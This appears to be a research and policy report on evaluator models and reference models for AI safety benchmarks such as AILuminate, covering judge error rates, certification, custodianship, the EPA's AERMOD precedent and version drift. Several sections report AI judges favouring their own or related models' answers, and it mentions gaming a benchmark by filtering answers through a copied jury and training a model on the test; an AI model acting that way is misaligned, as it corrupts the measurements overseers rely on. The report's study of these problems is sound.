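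Biology was an extreme case because the evaluators were poor at it. Fiedler measures their quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for guessing and one for a perfect evaluator. Mistral Large scored only 0.09 when marking Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 when marking Qwen's. In mathematics the evaluators were better and the errors smaller, but the raw verdicts still placed Gemma about four points behind Qwen, though the two were nearly equal. A jury fine-tuned for one task should do better, but the experiment shows that using the same evaluator for two systems doesn't guarantee that its errors cancel.

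Safety evaluators also differ in whether they mostly pass unsafe answers or raise false alarms. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people checked 200 verdicts by GPT-4o mini and disagreed with 14, of which 13 had passed an unsafe answer. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two evaluators made seven and eight mistakes on 185 answers, and all but one of each evaluator's mistakes were false alarms. So testers can't apply one standard correction to every evaluator.

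Language is another complication. *SalamahBench* (2026) compared evaluators with human labels on 1,440 Arabic answers. The best, a dedicated safety filter called Qwen3Guard, was right 84.7 per cent of the time. When general-purpose Arabic models judged the answers, their accuracy varied substantially depending on which of three models had written the answer.

Researchers use the correction in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from scientists' and AI systems' reviews of research papers were similar. Its sensitivity was 87.1 per cent and its specificity 96.8 per cent on 164 human-labelled pairs. The researchers used those figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, while acknowledging that this assumes the model is equally accurate across all of them.

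### Do evaluators favour their relatives?

An evaluator may rate its own answers, or those of models from the same family, too highly. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may give its own answers high ratings when they deserve them. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to separate bias from quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and both people and the nine models rated all 5,364 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and they also favoured other models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B rated its own too low.

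Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 evaluator models for the same bias on tasks where software can determine the right verdict, such as whether a reply avoids commas as instructed or a program passes its tests. On programming, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models. This ratio overstates the problem because it compares two small error rates. GPT-5 was also the most accurate evaluator on this test, with 97 per cent of its verdicts right. On following instructions, only two of the 12 models showed a statistically clear bias.

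The bias may matter more when the criteria are subjective. Pombal and colleagues found that it could shift a model's score by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of five evaluators from different families. A similar panel reduced the bias in the instruction-following test but didn't remove it.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evaluator models favour other models in their own family, with no model judging its own answers. Evaluators from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Qwen initially looked strongly biased and Yi hardly at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. To account for this, the researchers compared how different evaluators treated the same family's answers. Those answers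 got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from an evaluator in their own family than from the others, with an average of 6.7.

Familiarity may explain part of the evaluators' bias towards their own model family. Text from that family was about twice as predictable to them, token by token, and the measured bias fell by 61 per cent when Awuni and colleagues took predictability into account. The order of the answers was a bigger problem than family, as swapping it changed the verdict in 55.4 per cent of cases.

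*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points to another cause. Ten models judged sets of constraints for stories, which have no writing style to recognise. Without labels showing who had chosen each set, the models no longer favoured their own. But labelling a set as the model's own raised its score, and labelling it as coming from elsewhere lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding names is therefore a simple and sensible precaution, though an evaluator may still respond to a familiar style.

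Most of this evidence concerns the quality of answers, so the effect on safety verdicts could be smaller, but it could still matter for a reference model. Suppose a chatbot's observed violation rate is 5.5 per cent and the reference's is 3.9 per cent, giving a ratio of 1.4 and a grade of "Good". If the jury includes models related to the reference and their leniency lowers its rate to 3.4 per cent, the ratio rises to 1.6 and the chatbot's grade drops to "Fair". The same leniency would affect every other system's grade.

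### Automated graders and human graders

The alternative to an evaluator model is usually a person, who also makes mistakes. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of using AI models as graders. It tests them on school essays, biology questions, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and chatbots' answers to harmful requests, all of which people had already graded.

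The simplest method, putting the marking rules in one prompt, was generally the best. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1 with this method had an average error of about 10 per cent of the scale. Asking an AI model to write more elaborate instructions raised the error to 44 per cent. Prometheus, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned for grading, had an error of 35 per cent. The Prometheus result is only weak evidence against fine-tuned evaluators like MLCommons', because Prometheus was built on a much older model and wasn't trained for this particular test.

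RAND also ran a small pilot with human graders. Three administrative assistants graded essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded biology answers. GPT-4.1's average error on the essays was 3 percentage points lower than the administrative assistants' 16 per cent. In biology, its error was 1.5 points lower than the research assistants' 14 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Grading with GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as grading with people.

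This is a good argument for using a model instead of non-experts on similar tasks. It is weaker for safety marking, because nobody in the pilot graded the harmful requests. It also doesn't show that a model can replace experts, whose marks were the standard of correctness for the essays and the biology. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark builders to check an automated grader against subject experts before using it.

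### What a certificate would need to cover

A certificate for an evaluator model would first have to define the model's task. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, makes this point about a planned human-AI judge in the institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*. She compares it with medicine, where regulators approve a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient. For AILuminate, the task might be to assess single answers in English from general-purpose chatbots, under a particular edition of the rules. The certificate wouldn't cover long conversations or specialist medical software. It would also need to name the evaluator's exact version, instructions and threshold.

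The certifier would then need human-labelled answers that the evaluator's builders had never seen. People agree much more on some tasks than others. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, two annotators agreed on whether an answer was unsafe in 182 of 183 cases. When two of Awuni and colleagues' annotators compared pairs of answers, they agreed on the better one, or on a tie, in only 66.5 per cent of 400 cases. A certificate for safety verdicts could therefore rest on more consistent human labels than one for general quality.

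Error limits should apply separately to each language, hazard and type of system, because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the evaluator's sensitivity is 95 per cent in both English and Arabic, but its specificity is 99 per cent in English and 96 per cent in Arabic. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 1 per cent of its answers in each language would appear to do so in 1.9 per cent of its English answers and 4.9 per cent of its Arabic ones.

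Such detail requires many human-labelled answers. To be 95 per cent confident that an evaluator wrongly flags less than 1 per cent of acceptable answers, a certifier must test it on about 300 acceptable answers and find no false alarms. Repeating this for each of AILuminate's 12 hazards in four languages would take 14,400 answers, or 43,200 human readings if three people label each one. Checking each type of chatbot separately would multiply the number of readings again.

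Fiedler's checklist for researchers could serve as the certificate's results page. The checklist covers sensitivity and specificity with their margins of error, whether the scores are corrected, and how much the evaluator's accuracy differs between the systems being compared. Because accuracy depends on those systems, the certificate should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year. It should expire sooner if anyone changes the evaluator or the marking rules.

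Finally, developers need a way to appeal, and a fair appeal has to recheck the reference model's flagged answers too. In the earlier example, 10,000 answers from each system would produce 668 flags for the chatbot and 392 for the reference. If people reread only the chatbot's flagged answers and removed the false alarms, the chatbot would have 380 flags left against the reference's 392. It would then appear slightly safer than the reference and be rated "Good", although it breaks the rules four times as often. Rereading the flagged answers from both would leave 380 and 95, which gives the true ratio of 4. That takes 1,060 human readings, far fewer than it takes to measure specificity precisely enough for the correction formula. This works as long as the evaluator misses the same share of violations in both systems and the people rereading the answers make no mistakes.

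### Schemes that come close

Nobody appears to certify evaluator models yet. The closest arrangement is the accreditation of testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory has the staff, equipment and methods to carry out particular tests, and NIST runs a programme of this kind in the United States. A laboratory could seek accreditation to run an AI safety benchmark, and it would then have to validate its evaluator as part of its method. This would be more useful than certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't establish how accurately a model marks answers.

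MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that a network of public AI institutes, including those of the UK, the US and the EU, agreed on principles such as reproducibility and transparency in testing. A future certifier could build on these principles, but they don't yet include a maximum error rate.

Other schemes check companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball prefers to regulate companies because models get small updates almost every week. That is a good reason not to certify a chatbot permanently, but it applies less to an evaluator, which its custodian can keep unchanged. The private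 bodies might well use evaluator models themselves, and the governments overseeing them would then need to know how accurate those models were.

Illinois has gone further. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a state law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028. The audits cover the developer's compliance, so they don't certify the evaluators behind its test results. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that supported the law, has defined four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. A similar scale could work for evaluators, with the highest level reserved for those an auditor has tested with full access.

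### Secret or open evaluators

MLCommons keeps its jury secret because a developer with a copy could use it to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score while the chatbot remained unsafe in ways the jury misses. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list this among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, rate its severity 0.9 out of 1, and credit AILuminate for keeping its evaluator private. Several of them also worked on AILuminate, so their endorsement isn't entirely independent, but the reasoning is sound.

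The drawback is that outsiders can't check the jury for the faults described above. They don't know whether any of its models are related to the reference model or to a chatbot the jury has marked. A company that gets a poor grade in Hindi can't find out whether the jury is simply worse at Hindi. Researchers could run an open evaluator on their own labelled answers and publish its errors. They could also rerun old tests with exactly the same evaluator. For research, where no contract or legal duty depends on the score, these advantages usually outweigh the risk.

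Developers have a much stronger reason to exploit an open evaluator when it assigns official grades, so secrecy is easier to justify in that case. The secrecy doesn't have to extend to the certifier. An independent body could test the secret jury of evaluator models on answers that the body keeps hidden, and publish the jury's sensitivity and specificity for each language and hazard without naming the models.

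Recent work suggests that a certifier could test an evaluator without seeing its weights or revealing the labelled answers. MINT Research reports that in August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused AILuminate prompts inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read. Google couldn't see the prompts and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. However, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. A certifier would need to depend less on the organisation it was checking.

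MLCommons could also publish each jury after replacing it. Researchers could then check old grades for favouritism, and developers would gain less from copying a retired jury than a current one, if the two were different enough. Publication would come too late for a company that had already lost a contract because of a wrong grade, so an appeal process would still be needed.

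## Who keeps the reference model and how it is changed

A custodian's work runs from choosing a reference model to retiring it, and little of it needs the kind of computing power companies use to train models.

| Task | What the custodian does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Picks a model, or writes a rule that picks one | Experts in testing, and lawyers if legal duties depend on the choice |
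| Store and secure | Keeps the weights, the software that runs them and a record that would reveal any tampering | A small security team and modest storage |
| Run | Repeats the test with the same version, instructions and settings | Engineers and a server with suitable chips |
| Publish | Releases results with dates, versions and margins of error | Statisticians |
| Correct | Investigates complaints, reruns tests and changes wrong grades | People to re-mark answers |
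| Approve changes | Tests each proposed change, hears objections and decides | Testers, and someone with the authority to decide |
| Retire | Sets an end date and keeps a working copy | Long-term funding |

A model with 15 billion parameters, the upper limit for AILuminate's reference systems, takes up about 30 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a memory stick. The official AILuminate test has 12,000 secret prompts in each language, according to MLCommons. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the reference model has to produce 6 million tokens per language, which would cost $60 even at $10 per million tokens, a high price for such a small model. Human readers would cost much more. Checking an evaluator model in four languages takes 43,200 human readings, which would cost $86,400 at an assumed $2 each.

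Keeping the conditions fixed is hard because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A reference model that breaks the rules 2 per cent of the time should produce about 240 violations in 12,000 answers, but chance alone could move that number by about 30 either way. The custodian can turn the randomness off, or run the test several times and use the average. Different chips or software can also change a model's answers slightly, so the custodian needs to keep the original software, along with some test questions and their expected answers.

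### Governments, companies or an international body

No public body has the job of keeping a general reference model, but several could take it on.

| Body | Mandate | Funding | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models, with an emphasis on national security | Federal budget | Set up to work through voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Studies and tests for serious risks from advanced AI | UK government | Set up to work through voluntary agreements |
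| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
| MLCommons | Builds shared benchmarks | Members' fees and other contributions | None |
| International network of AI institutes | Agrees on methods and runs joint tests | Its members | None |

CAISI and the UK institute have the technical staff, but their governments can quickly change the institutes' priorities. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes" in 2023. The UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department renamed its institute four months later, giving it more responsibility for defending American interests. Both institutes continued to test models after these changes. But a reference model may have to stay in place for years, so its custodian would need a mandate that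 a new minister couldn't easily change.

The AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers, but it would be choosing the standard and then penalising companies that fell short of it. The Commission could reduce this problem by giving the reference model to its Joint Research Centre, which already publishes scientific work on the AI Act and doesn't enforce it.

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software that began in 2018, and became a non-profit in 2020. Its founding board had representatives from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, along with a Harvard professor. It now has more than 125 members and affiliates, including companies, universities and non-profits. This gives it access to expertise that a government would struggle to hire, but companies that sell AI also help govern the organisation that grades it.

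In 2024 MLCommons agreed to develop safety tests with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The partnership produced a Chinese-language version of AILuminate. It also links MLCommons to a government and gives it knowledge of Chinese that many American testers lack, but the public gains no legal right to comment on a change of reference model or challenge one in court.

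An international custodian would be harder for one country to control. The existing network of AI institutes has no founding treaty and no laboratory of its own. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which kept the metal cylinder near Paris, has both, and its member states pay for it. But their General Conference, which makes the major decisions, normally meets only every four years.

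### How a model gets on the EPA's list

The closest precedent for an official reference model is in air pollution regulation. Nobody can measure the pollution from a factory that doesn't exist yet, so a company that wants a permit to build a large one in the United States has to estimate it with a computer model. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to specify which models companies should use. The agency lists its "preferred" models in a regulation called the *Guideline on Air Quality Models*, first published in 1978.

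The main model is AERMOD, which experts from the EPA and the American Meteorological Society developed for distances of up to 50 kilometres. It uses data on the chimney, the weather and the land to calculate how a plume of smoke spreads. It generally treats the pollution as densest in the middle of the plume and thinner towards the edges, following a bell curve. Most applicants run AERMOD itself. It serves as a reference model when someone wants to use a different model, which usually has to perform at least as well.

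Private developers can also submit models for the list. Current EPA rules require a model to run on common computers, come with full documentation and test data, and be usable by a typical state agency. The documentation has to compare the model's results with real measurements or another established method. The code can't be proprietary. Outside scientists review the model for the EPA, and the agency tests how well it predicts the highest pollution levels. If no model is clearly the most accurate, the agency can choose one because it is cheaper to run or more familiar.

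An AI custodian that copied these rules would have to choose a model with open weights. That would rule out GPT-4o, the reference model in the worked example by Hobbhahn and his co-authors.

A preferred model keeps its status only if applicants run it with the approved options. Someone may add a better data-entry screen, for example, but has to run a test case to show that the results haven't changed. If the results do change, the modified version counts as an alternative model and needs separate approval.

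### How an applicant justifies an alternative

A company can get approval for an alternative model in any of three situations:

- **It gives almost the same results.** The relevant figures have to be within 2 per cent of the preferred model's. If AERMOD predicts 100 micrograms of a pollutant per cubic metre, the alternative must predict between 98 and 102.
- **It is more accurate for this case.** The applicant has to show this by comparing both models with measured pollution.
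- **There is no preferred model for the job.** The alternative then needs a scientific review, a sound theoretical basis, adequate data, an agreed procedure and evidence that it isn't inappropriately biased. For a factory permit, that mainly means it must not tend to underestimate pollution.

An EPA regional office makes the decision, but it needs written agreement from the Model Clearinghouse, a central group that keeps decisions consistent across the country.

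The 2 per cent test suits AERMOD because the same inputs always produce the same result. It would be far too strict for a chatbot with the usual randomness. Two per cent of 240 violations is about five, and the reference model's own count could easily change by more than that on a second run. The route based on accuracy is more useful for AI because it lets an applicant show that the official reference is wrong. But it requires comparing both models with something like measured pollution, which for AILuminate would be human judgements of the same answers.

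### From ISC3 to AERMOD

Before AERMOD, the EPA's standard model was the Industrial Source Complex model, or ISC3. In April 2000 the agency proposed replacing it, and that June it held a public conference. EPA's *Revision to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2005) reports that AERMOD did at least as well as ISC3 in 19 of 20 comparisons with measured pollution. At one site, ISC3 predicted a daily peak about nine times too high, while AERMOD's prediction was about right. In the one comparison where ISC3 did better, AERMOD's prediction was about 25 per cent too high.

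AERMOD couldn't yet handle buildings that pull smoke down towards the ground, so the EPA proposed a second model for those cases. Users mostly accepted the science but disliked this plan, under which some factories would have needed both models. Nearly every commenter asked for one combined model. The developers built it, tested it on 17 sets of field data and published the results in September 2003.

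The EPA also ran the old and new models on 96 hypothetical pollution sources, so that companies could see how their own results might change. In the 48 cases on flat or gently rolling land where buildings didn't matter, AERMOD's predictions averaged 96 per cent of ISC3's. Some were much higher than ISC3's and others much lower, and these differences mattered more than the average to a company whose factory was close to a legal limit.

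The agency adopted AERMOD in November 2005. Local regulators could accept ISC3 for another year if an applicant submitted its plans in time. The change took more than six and a half years from the proposal to the end of that transition.

A better model can also show that existing factories are already breaking the limits. Under the EPA's rule for this situation, a new factory could still get a permit if it would add very little to the violation, but the state had to deal with the existing violation. If the factory would add more, its owner had to cut or offset its emissions first. An AI custodian would need a similar rule for chatbots that passed under an old reference model and fail under a new one.

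### How updates pass through public comment

The EPA can change the *Guideline* only through formal rulemaking. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. The law also requires a public conference on air quality modelling at least every three years.

The process can catch mistakes. In 2015 the EPA proposed two changes to how AERMOD handles very light winds, conditions in which the model often predicted too much pollution. About 30 of the 101 public comments supported both changes, many of them from industry groups and state agencies. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, disagreed and submitted its own analysis of older field tests. According to EPA's *Response to Comments on the Revisions to the Guideline* (2016), the agency repeated the analysis and found that the group was largely right.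 At one site, the first change made AERMOD underestimate pollution by about 40 per cent when applicants used detailed wind measurements.

The EPA then postponed the second change and limited the first to cases without those measurements. With simpler weather data from the same site, AERMOD had overpredicted pollution by a factor of about four, and the first change largely corrected this. If the agency had decided by counting votes, it would have adopted both changes in full.

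Until 2018, outsiders usually saw changes to AERMOD's science only when the EPA formally proposed them, and then had a month or two to respond. The EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024) explains how the agency now releases changes earlier, as "alpha" or "beta" options. Alpha options are experimental, and applicants can't use them for permits. Beta options have passed scientific review and testing, and applicants can use them with approval for an alternative model. Three beta options, including a better way to model traffic pollution, became part of the official model in 2024.

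MLCommons does something similar with new tests. Its draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, focuses on open-weight models and doesn't name them in the results. This lets researchers find faults in the benchmark before it affects anyone's reputation.

### What users complain of

The most common complaint is delay. In the 2015 consultation, 27 comments raised concerns that requiring the Clearinghouse to agree to every alternative model would hold up permits. Several industry groups asked for fixed deadlines. The EPA replied that it already sought the Clearinghouse's agreement in practice, and that the last five requests had taken the Clearinghouse 28 days on average. One took less than a day and another just over two months. That average excludes the time applicants spend building their cases, and the agency admitted that a few applicants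 had to start again.

Two commenters wanted an independent committee to review alternative models or advise on the process. The EPA refused because the law gives the decision to its Administrator and another layer of review would take longer. So the agency that helped develop AERMOD also decides when someone may use a rival model. Other commenters asked the EPA to approve an alternative once for everybody rather than for each permit. The EPA agreed to share the reasoning from earlier cases but still requires a separate approval each time.

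Similar complaints came up when AERMOD replaced ISC3. Some users thought one year was too short for the transition and 30 days too short to study the 2003 test results. The EPA also didn't post the data behind those results until three months after the comment period closed. It said nobody had asked for the data earlier, but an agency that wants others to check its work should publish the data without waiting for a request.

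### Public money or competing private bodies

Measuring AI well costs money, and the benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that this justifies public or "quasi-public" funding. In their model, a question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best AI systems can manage. As the systems improve, the questions have to get harder and fewer experts can write them, so costs rise faster and faster.

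Suppose a new set of questions would cost $1 million and be worth $5 million to everyone who relies on the results. A private producer that could collect only a tenth of that value, or $500,000, wouldn't pay for the work. A government could pay for it, because it also cares about the other $4.5 million.

The argument is convincing, although its model assumes the rising costs and the missing revenue rather than proving them. Esposito and Zhang's evidence on scarce experts comes from more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies such experts and would benefit from more spending on them. They recommend that test producers keep live questions secret but publish their procedures, under independent governance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for federal agencies to support the science of measuring AI but didn't propose a reference model.

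Ball argues for private bodies. He doubts that a central regulator or the usual standards process could adapt quickly enough to frontier AI. He wants the private certifiers in his scheme to compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance, because nobody yet knows which approach works best. Since joining would be voluntary, the certifiers would have to offer developers something better than the status quo.

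Competition between private bodies is useful for discovering better tests, but it is risky if each body also chooses its own reference model. Suppose three bodies use AILuminate's grading scale, but their reference models break the rules in 2, 3 and 4 per cent of answers. A chatbot that breaks them in 5 per cent would get "Fair" from the first two bodies and "Good" from the third. Its developer would choose the third, which would give the other two a reason to find a reference model that breaks the rules more often. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but a common reference model would prevent bodies from competing in this way.

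The best arrangement is probably for a public body to own the reference model and pay for its upkeep, while licensed private laboratories compete to run the tests. Weights and measures already work roughly this way in many countries, where private laboratories compete for customers but trace their measurements to the same national standards. This arrangement would also be cheap, since the public body would mainly be paying for a small staff and the human markers.

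### How fast the reference should change

The EPA's process is far too slow for choosing new AI reference models. EPA's *Clean Air Act Permit Modeling Guidance* still listed the 2024 *Guideline* as current in February 2026, and the previous versions dated from 2017 and 2005. The 2024 update was fairly quick, taking 13 months from proposal to final rule, and the EPA encouraged everyone to switch within another year. Even so, EPA's *2024 Appendix W Final Rule* lists a January 2025 notice, issued just after a change of president, that delayed the rule's effective date. States that had written an older version into their own rules had until February 2027 to update them. Users were still working out the details in October 2026, when the Air & Waste Management Association scheduled a three-day conference, A&WMA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models*, on putting the revisions into practice.

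If a custodian had proposed GPT-5 as a reference model when it came out in August 2025, the switch would have been complete in about September 2027 on the timetable of the 2024 update, or in early 2032 on the timetable of the change from ISC3 to AERMOD. By November 2026, GPT-5 was already far behind the best public model.

A slow process is fine when the reference model is used as an anchor. It is tolerable for a legal comparator if regulators can quickly suspend the comparator when new evidence shows that it is dangerous, but a slow process would be useless for a public floor.

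AILuminate's reference, by contrast, changes without any public discussion, so a company that loses a grade has had no chance to object.

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's thresholds and add to its benchmarks through delegated acts. These are detailed rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. A reference model adopted this way could change about once a year.

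A custodian could move even faster by debating the selection rule at length once, then applying it at each update instead of debating each model. The rule might specify open weights, a maximum size, a minimum usefulness score and a fixed date for each update. Corrections that don't change any results could go through immediately with a test case, as they do for AERMOD.

The people who approve a rule can't foresee every model that will qualify under it. A small model might qualify only because its developer trained it on the test. So the custodian should publish the new model's results next to the old one's, with the data, and allow 30 days for objections before the change takes effect. Some AERMOD users found 30 days too short, but they were studying a model that would stay in use for decades.

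## Version drift and the replacement of a reference

A custodian may plan to change its reference model once a year and then find that the model has changed in between. A developer can put new weights behind an old name. The weights can also stay the same while changes to the software that runs them alter the answers. Or the model may not change at all, while newer systems improve so much that comparing them with it becomes less informative. All three are forms of version drift, and they need different remedies. (AILuminate's reference moves too, but by a published rule.)

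### New weights under an old name

In mid-2023 many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). OpenAI offered both versions at the same time, labelled by date. In the first edition of the study, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent.

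All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have got full marks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, as they describe in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* on AI as Normal Technology. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

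Chen and his co-authors then revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. This result may not contradict the critics, because the two groups used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded the easy ones by leaving out numbers with a factor below 30. The revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that recognised only these and called everything else prime would score about 84 per cent, almost exactly what the March version scored. The March version may therefore have been able to do little more than check the last digit.

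The study also found changes that don't depend on the choice of numbers. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version's average answer to the prime questions was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. The June version also answered fewer sensitive questions. Over the same three months, GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model, improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent on the prime test.

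Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its long first stage of training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust cheaply and often. They were right that the study didn't show a loss of capability. But a change in behaviour is enough to cause problems with a reference model. If a safety benchmark used "GPT-4" as its reference and the new version refused more questions, every other chatbot's grade could fall. The dated versions prevent this as long as the custodian specifies one and the developer keeps it available.

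### The same weights with different answers

A dated version can still drift, because a model's answers also depend on the software and hardware that run it. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of poor answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models, and that the company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware.

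Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, reproduces the company's dates for the faults. One fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and got worse in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later added Opus 3 to the affected models. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company denied making its models worse to save computing power, writing, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load".

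Even a rare fault in a reference model could change a chatbot's grade. Suppose the reference normally breaks the rules in 2 per cent of its answers and the chatbot does so in 3.1 per cent. The chatbot's rate is 1.55 times the reference's, which is "Fair" on AILuminate's scale. Now suppose a fault garbles 1 per cent of the reference's answers and half of those break the rules. The reference's rate rises to about 2.5 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the chatbot becomes "Good". A custodian that ran the test in late August and never repeated it would have no reason to suspect the fault.

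In spring 2026 the changes were instead in a product, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Users complained for six weeks before the company identified three unrelated causes, one of them involving how much effort the model put into reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the changes reached different groups of users at different times and did not affect the weights or the API. A laboratory testing the model through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open with users, telling Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full.

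Open weights don't prevent this kind of drift. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model along with a template, a small file that arranges a conversation in the format the model was trained on. A developer tried to reproduce Moonshot's results with vLLM, a popular program for running models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the attempt and recommends using only the editions of Kimi K2 with a corrected template. Two laboratories that download "Kimi K2" a few months apart could therefore get different results.

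### Checking an endpoint against the weights

An endpoint is the address where a customer's software sends questions for a model. Many companies sell endpoints for the same open model, and some save money by quantising it, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether an endpoint gives the same answers as the original weights. Comparing one answer from each isn't enough, because even an unchanged model rarely gives the same answer twice.

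They use a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. The tester puts the same questions to the endpoint and to a copy of the original model, several times each. The test then measures how similar the answers to each question are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or letter:

distance = (similarity within the reference's answers) + (similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

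If both sets of answers come from the same model, an answer should be about as similar to those in the other set as to those in its own, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 per cent of positions on average, two from the endpoint at 16 per cent, and one from each at 11 per cent. The distance is then 0.12 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.06.

The tester still has to rule out chance. One way is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 99 per cent of the shuffled ones, the endpoint probably isn't running the original model in its original form.

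Gao and her co-authors first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 questions and an average of 10 answers to each, it caught a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time. It was much worse at detecting compression from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which is mild and common. It also detected a small amount of further training, even when the training was on programming and the test questions came from Wikipedia.

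They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies selling four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, counting both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as faithful. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's and two of Groq's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that he did the work at Stanford and did not share it with the company before publication.

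A failed test shows that the answers differ but doesn't show that they are worse. On programming questions, larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. A pass is limited evidence that the model is unchanged, because the test misses some alterations. Still, each check cost less than a dollar, so a custodian that has to use someone else's endpoint could afford to run one before every official test.

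Newer methods get more information from each answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based uniformity test, in which an auditor takes one answer from the endpoint and about a hundred from a local copy of the model. The auditor ranks the endpoint's answer among the local ones by the probability the local copy assigns to each. If the endpoint runs the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly over many questions. If too many are near the top, the endpoint is probably choosing likelier words than the original would.

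Another approach is to control the randomness. Software usually makes its random choices using a starting number called a seed, so two copies of a model with the same seed and settings should produce almost the same text. *DiFR* contrasts checks based on a shared seed with the statistical tests. A shared seed lets an auditor check individual answers, but only if the endpoint's owner cooperates.

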